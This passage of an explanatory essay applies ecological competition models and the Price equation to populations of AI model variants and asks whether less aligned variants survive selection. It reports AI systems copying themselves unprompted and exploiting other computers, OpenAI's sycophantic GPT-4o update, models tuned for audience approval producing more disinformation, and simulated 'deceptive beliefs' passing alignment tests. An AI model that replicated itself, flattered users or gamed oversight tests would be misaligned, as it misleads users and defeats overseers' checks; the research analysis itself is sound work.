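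They also doubt that anyone has overall control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), and hobbyists, platforms and competitors all choose which versions to keep. In a passage Boudry quotes, they write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry counts medieval crop varieties and dog breeds as products of breeding, even though they came from thousands of people choosing independently, often without a plan. Because these breeders wanted different things, they produced many types. By the same reasoning, AI systems should be less likely to converge on one type if many people with different criteria select them. Even if each selector kept only one variant, the market as a whole would still contain many.

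On cognitive capacity, Boudry gives the example of chess programs, which have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a weak comparison for agents that write code and use the internet, because a chess program can only play chess.

In July 2026, PNAS published Boudry's shorter commentary and the reply by Müller and colleagues. Boudry thought they had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. They answered that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by observable behaviour, so rare but catastrophic failures may go unnoticed. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability, but argued that the ability could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario.

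Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that breeders domesticated animals by selecting for outward traits for millennia without knowing anything about genetics. Boudry also argued that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

The April 2025 update counts against that last argument. It reached ChatGPT's users because the people who tried it liked it, so its behaviour did affect how many copies OpenAI ran. Boudry may well be right that this doesn't give a model interests. But selection can happen without interests as long as a model's behaviour affects how many copies are run, and an A/B test provides that link.

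In the ecosystem scenario, nobody chooses an allocation rule. The closest of the five is expansion while it pays, because copies persist wherever they can get enough computing power. That rule alone leaves one survivor, but early experiments with digital organisms produced several kinds at once. In Tierra, a system from more than 30 years ago, small programs competed for memory and processor time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how parasites appeared that relied on neighbouring programs to copy themselves, followed by resistant hosts and then parasites of the parasites. The proofs of exclusion don't apply to these programs because they affected one another directly and not just through their total number.

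Real systems may fall between the two scenarios. Harris expects people to keep deciding, at least at first, which AI systems get computing power, even as the systems increasingly design their own successors. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure where a system falls in this range. Regulators would check whether the system can start new instances by itself, whether changes persist, what produces those changes, what selects among them, and which outside resources the system can use, such as browsers and cloud computers.

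### Laboratory populations and commercial markets

Even where people control the copying, companies may not meet the conditions under which the standard equations of population genetics apply to families of models. Dalla Riva (2026) works out these conditions in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. The unit of selection is a whole trained model, which must stay fixed while in use. Its success must depend on its own performance and not on how common it is. Developers must choose the parents of the next generation with probability proportional to success, and the descendants must resemble their parents apart from random changes. The tasks must also stay roughly the same.

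Dalla Riva tested the theory on very small language models, which learned from translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. In a population that reproduced by the theory's rules, selection lowered the average error weakly but persistently. About 96 percent of the changes due to selection fell within the range that should contain 95 percent of them, which is good agreement. But Dalla Riva had built the selection rule into the experiment, so it tests the mathematics and gives no evidence about how companies choose models.

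Dalla Riva makes no larger claim, and considers the assumptions "more plausible in controlled microgpt populations than in commercial LLM markets". (Microgpt is the small program that inspired the experimental models.) Some departures from the assumptions are harmless, since developers who borrow one another's designs or engineer improvements deliberately may only reach the same result sooner. The serious problems arise when a model's success depends strongly on how common it is, when tasks change quickly, or when engineers change what counts as success.

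The records of OpenAI and Anthropic contain signs of all three. The fixed cost of serving a model makes a rare variant more expensive per user than a common one. OpenAI noted in May 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. After the failed update, it promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test looks good, which changes the deployment metric. The equations may still describe a pool over a few months in which the tasks, the metric and the set of variants stay the same. Beyond that, a figure such as 94 weeks to reach 99:1 is better read as a measure of the strength of selection than as a forecast.

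## Variants that serve different tasks and users

In the logistic models with a single total N, a new copy of one variant takes as much room from rival variants as from its own. That assumption is reasonable for three general assistants that answer the same questions, but it poorly describes a coding variant and one that answers a company's phones, because another phone agent hardly affects how much coding work is left. When each variant competes mainly with its own copies, several variants can persist even if their carrying capacities differ.

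### Competition coefficients

Gause's equations for two species allow for this:

dn_1/dt = a_1·n_1·(1 − (n_1 + α·n_2)/K_1)

dn_2/dt = a_2·n_2·(1 − (n_2 + β·n_1)/K_2)

K_1 and K_2 are the numbers of copies that variants 1 and 2 each reach on their own. The *competition coefficient* α measures how much room one copy of variant 2 takes from variant 1, counted in copies of variant 1. If α is 0.2, five copies of variant 2 slow variant 1's growth as much as one more copy of variant 1 would. The coefficient β measures the effect of variant 1 on variant 2 in the same way. If both coefficients are 0, the variants occupy separate niches and don't affect each other's growth. If both are 1, they compete for exactly the same work, and the growth of each depends on their combined number.

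To find the survivors, let one variant fill the pool and then add a few copies of the other. Variant 2 on its own settles at K_2 copies, which take up α·K_2 of variant 1's places. Variant 1 can therefore enter if α·K_2 is less than K_1. By the same reasoning, variant 2 can enter a pool held by variant 1 if β·K_1 is less than K_2. This gives four outcomes:

| Variant 1 can enter (α < K_1/K_2) | Variant 2 can enter (β < K_2/K_1) | Outcome |
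|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Only variant 1 survives |
| No | Yes | Only variant 2 survives |
| No | No | One survives, and the starting numbers decide which |
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |

The growth rates a_1 and a_2 are not in the table. They affect how fast the variants reach the outcome, but they can affect which outcome occurs only when it depends on the starting numbers. Gause wrote that one species must disappear with "usual" values of α and β but, as Karev and Berezovskaya point out, never explained which values are usual.

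When both variants persist, their numbers settle at

n_1 = (K_1 − α·K_2)/(1 − α·β) and n_2 = (K_2 − β·K_1)/(1 − α·β)

Karev and Berezovskaya work through a case with K_1 = K_2 = 1, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Variant 1 settles at 0.8/0.98 = 0.816 and variant 2 at 0.9/0.98 = 0.918. Each has fewer copies than it would have alone, but their combined total is 73 percent higher than either could reach alone, because they do partly different work.

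A much weaker variant can also persist. Suppose that variant 1 could reach 10,000 copies alone and variant 2 only 5,000, with α and β both 0.3. Variant 1 settles at about 9,340 copies and variant 2 at about 2,200, or 19 percent of the total. If both coefficients were 0.6, 10,000 copies of variant 1 would limit variant 2's growth as much as 6,000 copies of variant 2 would. That is more than the 5,000 variant 2 could reach alone, so variant 2 would disappear.

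For both variants to persist, each must limit itself more than it limits its rival. One copy of variant 1 lowers variant 1's growth by 1/K_1 of its maximum and variant 2's growth by β/K_2 of its maximum. The condition β·K_1 < K_2 means that 1/K_1 is larger than β/K_2. Karev and Berezovskaya give the correct inequalities but reverse the comparison in the sentence explaining them, describing competition within each species as weaker than competition between species. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, states the comparison correctly.

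If each variant limits its rival's growth more than its own, whichever gets far enough ahead eliminates the other. With equal growth rates and capacities and both competition coefficients at 1.5, a variant that starts with 60 percent of the copies eliminates one that starts with 40 percent. Karev and Berezovskaya connect this case with Park's flour beetles, where one species always died out but not always the same one. Something similar could happen among AI variants if outside developers wrote their tools only for the most common one, so that each new copy further limited its rivals' growth.

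### Stable coexistence and ties

The shared limit is the case in which both coefficients are 1 and the two capacities are equal. It lies on the boundary between the four outcomes. Both variants persist there too, but a variant that becomes rare has no tendency to recover.

Suppose a software fault deletes 99 percent of variant 1's copies in Karev and Berezovskaya's example. Variant 2 expands slightly, to nearly 1, and still takes up only a fifth of variant 1's room. Variant 1 therefore grows at about 80 percent of its full rate and returns to 0.816. In general, a rare variant 1 grows at the rate

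a_1·(1 − α·K_2/K_1)

Under a shared limit, this expression is zero, which is why a rare variant there stays rare.

Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* measures stable coexistence by whether competitors recover from low numbers. *Equalizing* mechanisms reduce the average differences in fitness between competitors, while *stabilizing* mechanisms increase how much competitors limit themselves relative to how much they limit each other. Only stabilizing mechanisms are essential for stable coexistence. A rule that stops all variants at the same total equalizes them as much as any rule can, but it does not stabilize their coexistence.

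The amount of overlap between two variants' niches also affects how long both survive chance fluctuations in their numbers. Badali and Zilman (2019), in *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion*, calculated how long two equally good competitors last when individual births and deaths are random. With no overlap, the average time until one dies out is about e^K/(2K) lifetimes, where K is the number that each can reach alone. That is about 12 million lifetimes for K = 20 and about 10^41 for K = 100. With complete overlap and equal starting numbers, the standard formula for random replacement gives about 14 lifetimes for K = 20 and 69 for K = 100. At any overlap short of complete, part of the time until one dies out still grows exponentially with K, so even a small difference between niches protects both variants if the pool is large enough.

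Having its own niche also helps a newcomer establish itself. Badali and Zilman found that the chance of a successful invasion falls linearly as niche overlap rises and depends little on population size. In their model, a single copy whose niche overlaps 80 percent with an established rival's has about a one-in-five chance of invading successfully.

### Counting the limiting factors

A *limiting factor* is anything that affects the variants' growth and depends on their numbers, such as unfilled demand for one kind of work. In 1970 the ecologist Simon Levin extended the exclusion principle to many species and factors, showing that no stable equilibrium is possible if the species outnumber the factors that limit them.

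For example, suppose a coding specialist and a writing specialist each break even when a completed task of their kind sells for 40 cents. Each expands until the price of its work falls to that level. Now add a generalist that splits its time equally between coding and writing. If it needs an average price of 45 cents to break even, it loses money and disappears. If it needs only 35 cents, it keeps expanding after the specialists have stopped. If the two kinds of work are equally plentiful, both prices then fall to 35 cents and both specialists disappear. All three can maintain their numbers only if the generalist breaks even at exactly 40 cents.

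Each variant whose numbers stay steady adds one equation, and each limiting factor adds one unknown. Three variants limited by two factors therefore give three equations in two unknowns, which have a solution only by coincidence. Armstrong and McGehee show that even then, coexistence would not be stable. A stable equilibrium persists under any slight change to the equations, but when variants outnumber factors, some slight change always removes the equilibrium.

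The bound is only the maximum number of variants that can survive. Two kinds of work can support two variants, but they may support only one if the same variant is better at both.

### More competitors than factors

Levin's bound applies to populations whose sizes settle to steady values. Armstrong and McGehee describe a computer simulation in which two predator species persist indefinitely on one prey species because the population sizes keep fluctuating.

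Predator 1 needs a prey density of 100 to maintain its population, and predator 2 needs about 110. At constant densities, predator 1 would eat the prey down to 100 and starve predator 2. But when predator 1 is alone, it cycles: it multiplies, eats most of the prey, starves, and multiplies again when the prey recovers. Its eating rate has a limit, so it gains little when prey is abundant and needs an average density over the cycle higher than 100. In the simulation that average is above 110, which is enough for predator 2 to invade because its growth rises in proportion to prey density. When predator 2 is alone, it holds the prey steady at about 110, and predator 1 can invade.

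Others later extended the result to any number of species on one living resource. Armstrong and McGehee do not consider its conditions unusual, since real predators can eat only so fast and real populations fluctuate. They also warn about the method, because with three or more competitors, each may be able to increase when rare and yet all may swing closer and closer to extinction.

The exception probably does not help variants that compete only for a fixed stock of chips. Armstrong and McGehee treat space as a resource that becomes free when its occupant dies, unlike prey, which breed. With a single such resource, population sizes settle, and the competitor that can survive on the least free resource excludes the others. Demand could behave more like prey if customers' unmet needs built up when copies were scarce and ran down when copies were plentiful.

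Changes in the environment can have a similar effect. Stevenson simulated two species foraging on a grid of 2,500 cells, identical except for how readily they reproduced. In constant conditions, the faster breeder eliminated the slower one in every run, after an average of 654 generations for one pairing and 1,223 for another. When summers and winters alternated, the slower breeder carried larger reserves into winter and the faster one recovered quickly in spring. Both species then survived for more than a million generations in some runs, but only within narrow ranges of season length and breeding rate. The nearest equivalent in AI might be one variant that is cheap to keep through quiet periods and another that a company can expand quickly when demand jumps.

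### Tasks, users, prices and hardware

Different tasks are the most obvious limiting factors for AI variants. Demand for coding and demand for phone support can run out separately, so each can support a specialized variant. Different user groups can also be separate limiting factors for a single task, for example if lawyers and schoolchildren want different things from a writing assistant.

Variants can also coexist at different prices. In a single market where all completed tasks are interchangeable, the variant with the lowest cost per completed task displaces the rest. But if some customers pay only for difficult work that the cheap variant cannot do, an expensive variant can survive by serving them while the cheap one serves everyone else. Variants that run on different machines also don't compete for hardware. A small model on people's phones uses none of the data-centre capacity that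 a large model needs, although the two may still compete to answer the same questions.

These factors count separately only if the variants depend on them differently. If every customer buys one assistant for both coding and writing, always in the same proportions, the two tasks count as one factor.

Two variants that do different tasks can both survive a shortage of chips, provided that the company moves chips to wherever they earn most. In the pricing example, one variant completed 60 percent of its tasks at 30 cents per attempt and the other 55 percent at 22 cents. When they sold the same work, the cheaper one ended with all 4,000 chips. Suppose instead that they do different kinds of task, and that the price of each kind falls as before, but only as more copies do that kind. Each variant then earns less per copy as its own copies increase, so the company moves chips until a copy of either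 variant earns the same amount. That happens at about 1,650 copies of the 60 percent variant and 2,350 of the other, with both earning 20 cents per attempt. If a fault removed half of either variant's copies, each remaining copy would earn more, and the company would have a reason to restore the lost ones.

If the company instead only assigned vacant chips and never moved a chip from one variant to another, the variants' shares would stop changing once every chip was in use, as under any shared limit. Separate tasks would then make no difference until some copies stopped running.

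Kuperman and Wio's *Competition Among Companies* models firms that draw on one source of wealth. In the basic version, only the firm with the highest ratio of gains to running losses survives. If each firm also limits its own growth, slowing more as it gets larger, four firms with ratios of 5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1 can all coexist. For some parameter values, a firm with a lower ratio becomes the largest. But if the strongest firm reduces its self-limitation far enough, the others die out one at a time. A developer that turns a specialist AI model into a generalist weakens self-limitation in a similar way, because the model's growth no longer stops once it has met the demand in its original niche.

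### How similar the survivors can be

Coding and phone support are clearly different, but many tasks shade into one another. Ecologists represent this by placing each species on a line, such as the size of seed that a bird eats, and letting competition weaken with distance. Szabó and Meszéna (2006), in *Limiting similarity revisited*, used the overlap

α = e^(−x²/(2σ²))

where x is the distance between two species and σ sets how far competition reaches. They call 2σ the *competition width*. At that distance the overlap is 0.135.

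When two variants overlap equally in both directions, both persist if the weaker one's capacity is more than α times the stronger one's. At a distance of 0.5σ, the weaker variant needs at least 88 percent of the stronger variant's capacity. At σ it needs 61 percent, and at 2σ only 14 percent. Similar variants can therefore coexist only if they are almost equally good. To recover, according to Szabó and Meszéna, a declining species needs the resources it frees to benefit mainly its own remaining members. If a rival uses nearly the same resources, it gains almost as much from the decline as those members do.

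They simulated a crowded line, starting with 1,001 evenly spaced and equally common species. When capacity was the same everywhere on a stretch of the line and zero outside it, nearly all the species died out, and the survivors were about 1.8σ apart. Species at the two ends had competitors on only one side, so they became common and eliminated their neighbours. The species on the far side of each resulting gap then gained an advantage, and the pattern spread inward.

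Real capacities would vary irregularly, so Szabó and Meszéna also tried jagged capacity curves, with 50 random versions for each setting. The survivors' average spacing was again close to the competition width, at roughly 2 to 2.6σ. Their exact positions differed from run to run.

By contrast, all 1,001 species persisted when capacity followed a smooth bell curve wider than the reach of competition. But an arbitrarily small change to the curve can destroy this kind of coexistence, much as a small difference in capacity breaks a tie. *Species competition* (2008) describes another exception, which Scheffer and van Nes found in 2006, where nearly identical species form clusters with wide gaps between them. A market with several similar coding models and several similar companion models, but little in between, would show the same pattern.

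Szabó and Meszéna treat the spacing as a rule of thumb, and applying it requires knowing σ. For AI variants, σ would have to be estimated from data on how readily users replace one model with another for a given task. A company could offer a hundred differently named models that occupy only a few niches.

### When users compete with one another

Niches can arise even among people who all want the same thing, if an answer loses value when others have it too. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, analyses this as a game. Each of n players uses an AI model to produce one item, such as an advertising slogan. An item of type k is worth d_k to a player who is the only one to produce it. If C players produce the same type, each receives

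d_k/C^γ

The exponent γ sets the penalty for duplication. The players share the value equally when γ = 1 and do not compete when γ = 0.

Raghavan assumes that players with the same aim who use the same model can change how often each item appears but not the model's ranking of items from most to least likely. A player can make unlikely items appear more often, for example, but not more often than items ranked above them. Without this assumption, every player could get different items from the same model, and the choice of model would hardly matter.

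Suppose two players share one model and can produce either of two items, worth 3 and 2, with γ = 1. A player alone would always choose the item worth 3. If both did so, each would get 1.5, and either could do better by switching. In equilibrium, each produces the item worth 3 four fifths of the time, which makes the two items equally rewarding on average. To maximise their combined value, they would produce it only three fifths of the time.

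Raghavan proves that this pattern is general. Adding players or raising the penalty for duplication makes the equilibrium more diverse. But the equilibrium is never more diverse than the arrangement best for everyone, because a player who picks a popular item ignores the loss to the others. The best arrangement is worth at most twice as much as the equilibrium.

Next, Raghavan lets players choose among models. A simplified version shows how a weaker model keeps users. Suppose model A can produce only an item worth 3, model B can produce only an item worth 2, and users of the same model split the value equally. A lone player chooses A. Of five players, three choose A and two choose B, and everyone receives 1. If one of B's users moved to A, B's remaining user would receive 2 and A's four users only 0.75 each, so one of A's users would gain by switching to B. The coexistence is stable because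 each model's users lower one another's payoffs more than they lower those of the other model's users.

A third model whose item is worth 0.5 would attract nobody while there are few players. With ten players, A and B give everyone 0.5. An eleventh player would get only 0.43 from A or 0.4 from B, and so does better with the third model. A model whose item is worth nothing never gets a user, however many players there are.

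Raghavan's results for several models are more complicated, because real models can produce many items. A model that is better for a single player may end up with fewer users than its rival when there are many players. Almost any model can be turned into a worse one that never gains any users, for example by moving a worthless item to the top of the original's ranking. Only a model that ranks every item correctly by value can hold the whole market against every possible rival.

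### The word-game experiment

Raghavan tested these predictions with the word game Scattergories, in which players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter, such as a fish beginning with S. Under the usual rules, an answer scores only if nobody else gives it. In the main calculations, players who give the same valid answer split the point instead.

The test covered six small open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Nemotron Mini 4B and Phi-3.5 mini. A seventh model, Qwen2.5 7B, was used to check whether answers were valid. Raghavan drew 25 combinations of letter and category and collected 2,000 answers per model for each combination at each *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. From these answers, Raghavan computed which models and temperatures up to 15 self-interested players would choose. No people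 took part, so the market shares come from calculated equilibria.

For a single player, Llama 3.1 was the best of the six models, with a valid answer 92 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Phi-3.5. With many players, the order reversed, and in a contest between these two models a clear majority chose Phi-3.5. Llama 3.1's first answer was usually right, but many of the different answers it produced at higher temperatures were wrong. Phi-3.5's first answer was wrong more often, but it could produce a wider range of valid answers.

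Once there were enough players, both models in every pair won some users. This held even for Llama 3.2, which came from the same family as Llama 3.1 and did worse than it at every level of competition. The six models differed in quality but could all play the game, and Raghavan notes that a sufficiently poor model would probably have won no users.

The results also supported the assumption about rankings fairly well. Raghavan tried 11 prompts at three temperatures for each model, including prompts that asked for answers nobody else would think of. The rankings changed much less between prompts than between models, and automatically sorting all the results into six groups put each model's results in a separate group.

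Another experiment used images instead of words. Players chose among four image models from 2024 and 2025 (CogView4, FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-Sigma) to produce an app icon from a description, and the player whose image was closest to the real icon won. CogView4's images were the closest on average and PixArt-Sigma's the furthest away. In games with up to 20 players, some players still chose models other than CogView4, and the models' shares of players became more even as the number of players grew.

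These tests were small and used models far behind those of late 2026. The mechanism should also work with better models and at larger scale, but only where duplicates lose value. Raghavan contrasts this with teachers who use AI to write homework problems. A problem set is no worse because another school has a similar one, so every teacher can use the same best model. A correct tax calculation or a working piece of code also keeps its value when duplicated. For such tasks, only differences in the tasks or the users can create niches.

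### Platforms and retraining

Often the user doesn't choose the model at all, because a platform such as a design app has already done so. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study platforms that each offer one model and compete for users with different tastes. In one of their examples, two platforms choose between two models, and two user groups of equal size go wherever the score is higher for them:

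| Model | Score with group A | Score with group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |

A platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the score they give it. If both platforms offered model 2, they would split the users and receive about 0.41 each. A platform that switches to model 1 attracts all of group A and receives 0.45, while the other keeps group B and receives 0.40. Neither platform would then gain by switching, so model 1 stays in the market because group A prefers it, despite its much lower average score.

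If model 2 is better for both groups, both platforms choose it. All platforms can also settle on the largest group's best model if that group is big enough. By Wei and colleagues' formula, two thirds of users is enough when the model's lead within that group is as big as any gap between models in the other groups.

Adding models doesn't always add variety. In another example, a new model that is good for everyone replaces both specialists, and users are slightly worse off on average. In a test with five versions of an image generator, variety increased when the new version was good at different kinds of picture, but fell when it was a close substitute for the leader, as the rule about similarity would suggest.

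All these models take the variants' abilities as given, but developers retrain their systems on data from the people who use them. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, analyse services that improve for their current users while those users gradually move to whichever service works best for them. In every stable outcome, each group of users ends up with a single service, so the market as a whole can have as many survivors as there are groups.

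Retraining can also make a niche hard to leave. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) adds preferences that do not depend on quality, such as brand loyalty. A service gets no data from people who never use it, and people it serves badly have little reason to start. When such preferences count for at least half of users' choices, a service can fit its own users perfectly and become arbitrarily bad for everyone else, even though some model would serve the whole population well.

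## Whether less aligned variants survive

The equations for growth, capacity and overlap contain no term for alignment. A *less aligned* variant is one that serves the real interests of its developers and users less well than its rivals do, whatever its score. If it has the same growth rate and capacity as a more aligned variant, it does equally well. What happens to less aligned variants depends on how alignment varies with growth across the pool, which George Price's equation expresses as a single number, the covariance.

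### The Price equation

Give each variant a number z_i for how well aligned it is, and let z̄ be the average over all copies. Let f_i be the factor by which the variant multiplies in one round, and f̄ the average factor. A variant with share x_i before the round has share x_i·f_i/f̄ after it. Subtracting the old average alignment from the new one leaves the sum of x_i·(f_i/f̄ − 1)·z_i. This is the covariance between relative growth and alignment, which is positive if better-aligned variants tend to grow faster than average and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. Copying can change alignment too, so the form that Harris derives has a second term:

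change in z̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here z′ is the expected alignment of a variant's new copies, and the average weights each variant by its share of all new copies. If copying is exact, z′ equals z and only the covariance is left. If growth is also continuous, z̄ changes at the rate Cov(growth per copy, z).

The derivation does not require anyone to measure z. A company that selects only on usage will still raise the alignment of its pool if aligned variants attract more usage than the others, and lower it if they attract less.

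Take the three variants with growth rates of 1, 2 and 3 per month, equal starts and a headroom of 10, and suppose that the pool holds a million copies and one variant is less aligned. Score that variant 0 and the other two 1, so that z̄ is the share of aligned copies. The table compares the outcome under a shared limit, where all three persist, with the outcome when turnover lets the fastest exclude the others:

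| Less aligned variant | Covariance at the start | Less aligned copies, all persist | Less aligned copies, one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | +0.33 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 245,000 | 0 |
| Fastest | −0.33 | 665,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the less aligned variant is the slowest, 90,000 copies of it keep running under persistence, while none remain under exclusion. If it is the fastest, it gets about 66 percent of the pool under persistence and all of it under exclusion. In the middle row, the covariance starts at zero but turns positive once the slowest variant has lost some of its share, because the middle variant then grows more slowly than the average.

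The last two columns each average a third of a million copies. So if the metric carries no information about alignment, and the less aligned variant is equally likely to be any of the three, its expected number of copies is the same under persistence and exclusion. The risk differs, because exclusion leaves either none of its copies or a million. If the company instead knows that the less aligned variant is either the slowest or the fastest, exclusion leaves fewer of its copies on average only when the chance that it is the fastest is below about 21 percent.

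Less aligned copies can be numerous even if they are a small share of the total. If there were 90,000 of them, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per day of doing something catastrophic, one would do so about every 11 days.

### What audiences reward

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 suggests that the covariance can be negative in practice. Users' ratings had favoured the flattering behaviour twice, first in training and then in the A/B test. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which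 had been holding sycophancy in check". The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The update also contained several improvements, and users may have liked it for those, which weakens the case as evidence. OpenAI's account also includes no figures for how strongly users preferred the update.

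El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured a similar trade-off. They tuned two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over audiences with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. One training method taught the model to write more like the majority's choice. The other also taught it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

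On new material, the tuned models usually beat the originals, though not by much. The largest gain was Qwen's in social media, where the second method won it 57.5 percent of the votes against its untuned self. In sales, Qwen hardly improved at all. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check every message for harmful behaviour. These are the rates before and after training with the second method:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
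|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One tuned model described a watch's case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation in posts, which fell by more than a quarter.

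The paper's main figures are relative increases, such as 189 percent for disinformation in Qwen's posts, and most start from a low base. In a pool where the tuned Llama had completely replaced the original, a million sales pitches would include about 26,000 misleading ones instead of 22,800. The change in disinformation in Qwen's posts is larger, from about 16,600 per million to 47,900. Not everyone would count populist rhetoric as misalignment, and El and Zou accept that it can reflect genuine public sentiment.

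The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the tuned Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to its 55.9 percent win rate with the simulated audience. If a company multiplied each model's share by its win rate every week, the tuned model would grow from half of the pool to 99 percent in about 20 weeks at these win rates.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience that had demographic profiles instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in campaigns increased again, by an average of 18 and 19 percent. But disinformation in campaigns didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 percent. The sign of the covariance therefore depends on the audience as well as the behaviour. El and Zou also point out that real users know things the simulated ones do not, and might punish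 a fabricated claim.

### Selecting on an alignment test

A company could add an alignment test to the metric. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) asked what happens over many generations if such a test is imperfect.

Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", Eicher's word for any piece of information that influences behaviour. A belief has a signal, which is its effect on the test score, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of those beliefs. A model's chance of becoming a parent of the next generation is proportional to e^(β·score), as in the logit rule, but β is now the strength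 of selection. In the simplest version, children are exact copies of their parents. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

The correlation between signal and value, ρ, determines how many deceptive beliefs there are to begin with. In the simplest version, their expected share is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

which is 25 percent at ρ = 0, about 10 percent at ρ = 0.8, and zero at ρ = 1. After selection on a test with ρ = 0, deceptive beliefs made up 34.7 percent of the total, and the average true value was close to zero. With a perfect correlation, there were no deceptive beliefs and the average value was about 0.4. The final test scores were nearly the same in every case, between 0.39 and 0.43. A developer who saw only the scores would have had no way to tell a good population from a bad one.

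Selection strength (β) made little difference to the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19.0 and 21.4 percent across all the values Eicher tried. Stronger selection led to the end state sooner, but with exact copying it could act only on the combinations of beliefs present at the start. Making a flawed test count for more or less would therefore do little to reduce deceptive beliefs.

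In a second version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs had the same average signal, 0.7, but their average values were 0.7 and −0.7. Neutral beliefs had a signal of 0.2 and a value of 0.1. The test can remove neutral beliefs, but it can't favour benign beliefs over deceptive ones, or the reverse, because their average signals are equal.

When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs ended at 31.8 percent. Eicher finds this troubling, but the 10 percent is the size of one cluster, while the 31.8 percent counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, probably including many from the neutral cluster. Some of the increase was therefore probably there before selection began. The average true value is easier to interpret, and it fell to zero when the deceptive cluster supplied about 30 percent of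 the initial beliefs. The population then did no net good, despite passing its tests.

*Mutation* replaces some inherited beliefs with random ones from the whole range, which gave selection new beliefs to act on in every generation. At the highest selection strength, mutation raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, the true value fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

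Eicher then tried several remedies. Replacing test questions over time with new ones that targeted common deceptive beliefs did not clearly change the test score, and it lowered the average true value by 0.06. Using evaluators who gradually became better at recognising true value cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the test score by 0.10. Eicher calls that an economically destructive choice, since a company would be deploying models that scored worse. Combining both measures with mutation worked best, cutting the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 percentage points and raising the average true value by 0.12, with no measurable loss of test score.

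This is plausibly because a better test helps only while the population still contains better variants to select, and mutation supplies them. But Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so the new questions may have contributed nothing. The paper's conclusion also lists the score among the improvements, although its statistical test found no difference. Because the simulated beliefs are independent numbers, the results are evidence about the logic of testing, not about how common such beliefs are in real models.

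### Systems that design their successors

Eicher's mutations are random, but the AI programs in Harris's model design their own successors. A program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its successors.

A program's long-run success depends mostly on its *lineage exponent*, the geometric mean across generations of its descendants' average fitness in each generation, and little on its own fitness. For example, if the average fitness of a program's descendants alternates between 1 and 4, they multiply fourfold every two generations, so the exponent is 2. A rival whose descendants always average 2.2 will overtake them, even though the arithmetic mean of 1 and 4 is 2.5. Likewise, a program that scores poorly but designs excellent successors can displace one that scores well but designs poor successors.

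Harris proves that a descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's. When every lineage has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent has dropped below the original program's eventually loses its whole share. A branch with an equal exponent can also disappear. For example, if one line has a constant fitness of 1 and another has a fitness of t/(t + 1) in generation t, both have an exponent of 1, but the second line shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/t.

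None of this makes fitness rise. If every program designs a single successor and each successor is worse than the last, selection has no alternatives to act on, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris excludes this with a condition called *η-locking* (η is the Greek letter eta). Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and can produce only more locked copies. A company would meet the condition if it always kept a fixed fraction of each release running unmodified and copied that fraction in proportion to its success.

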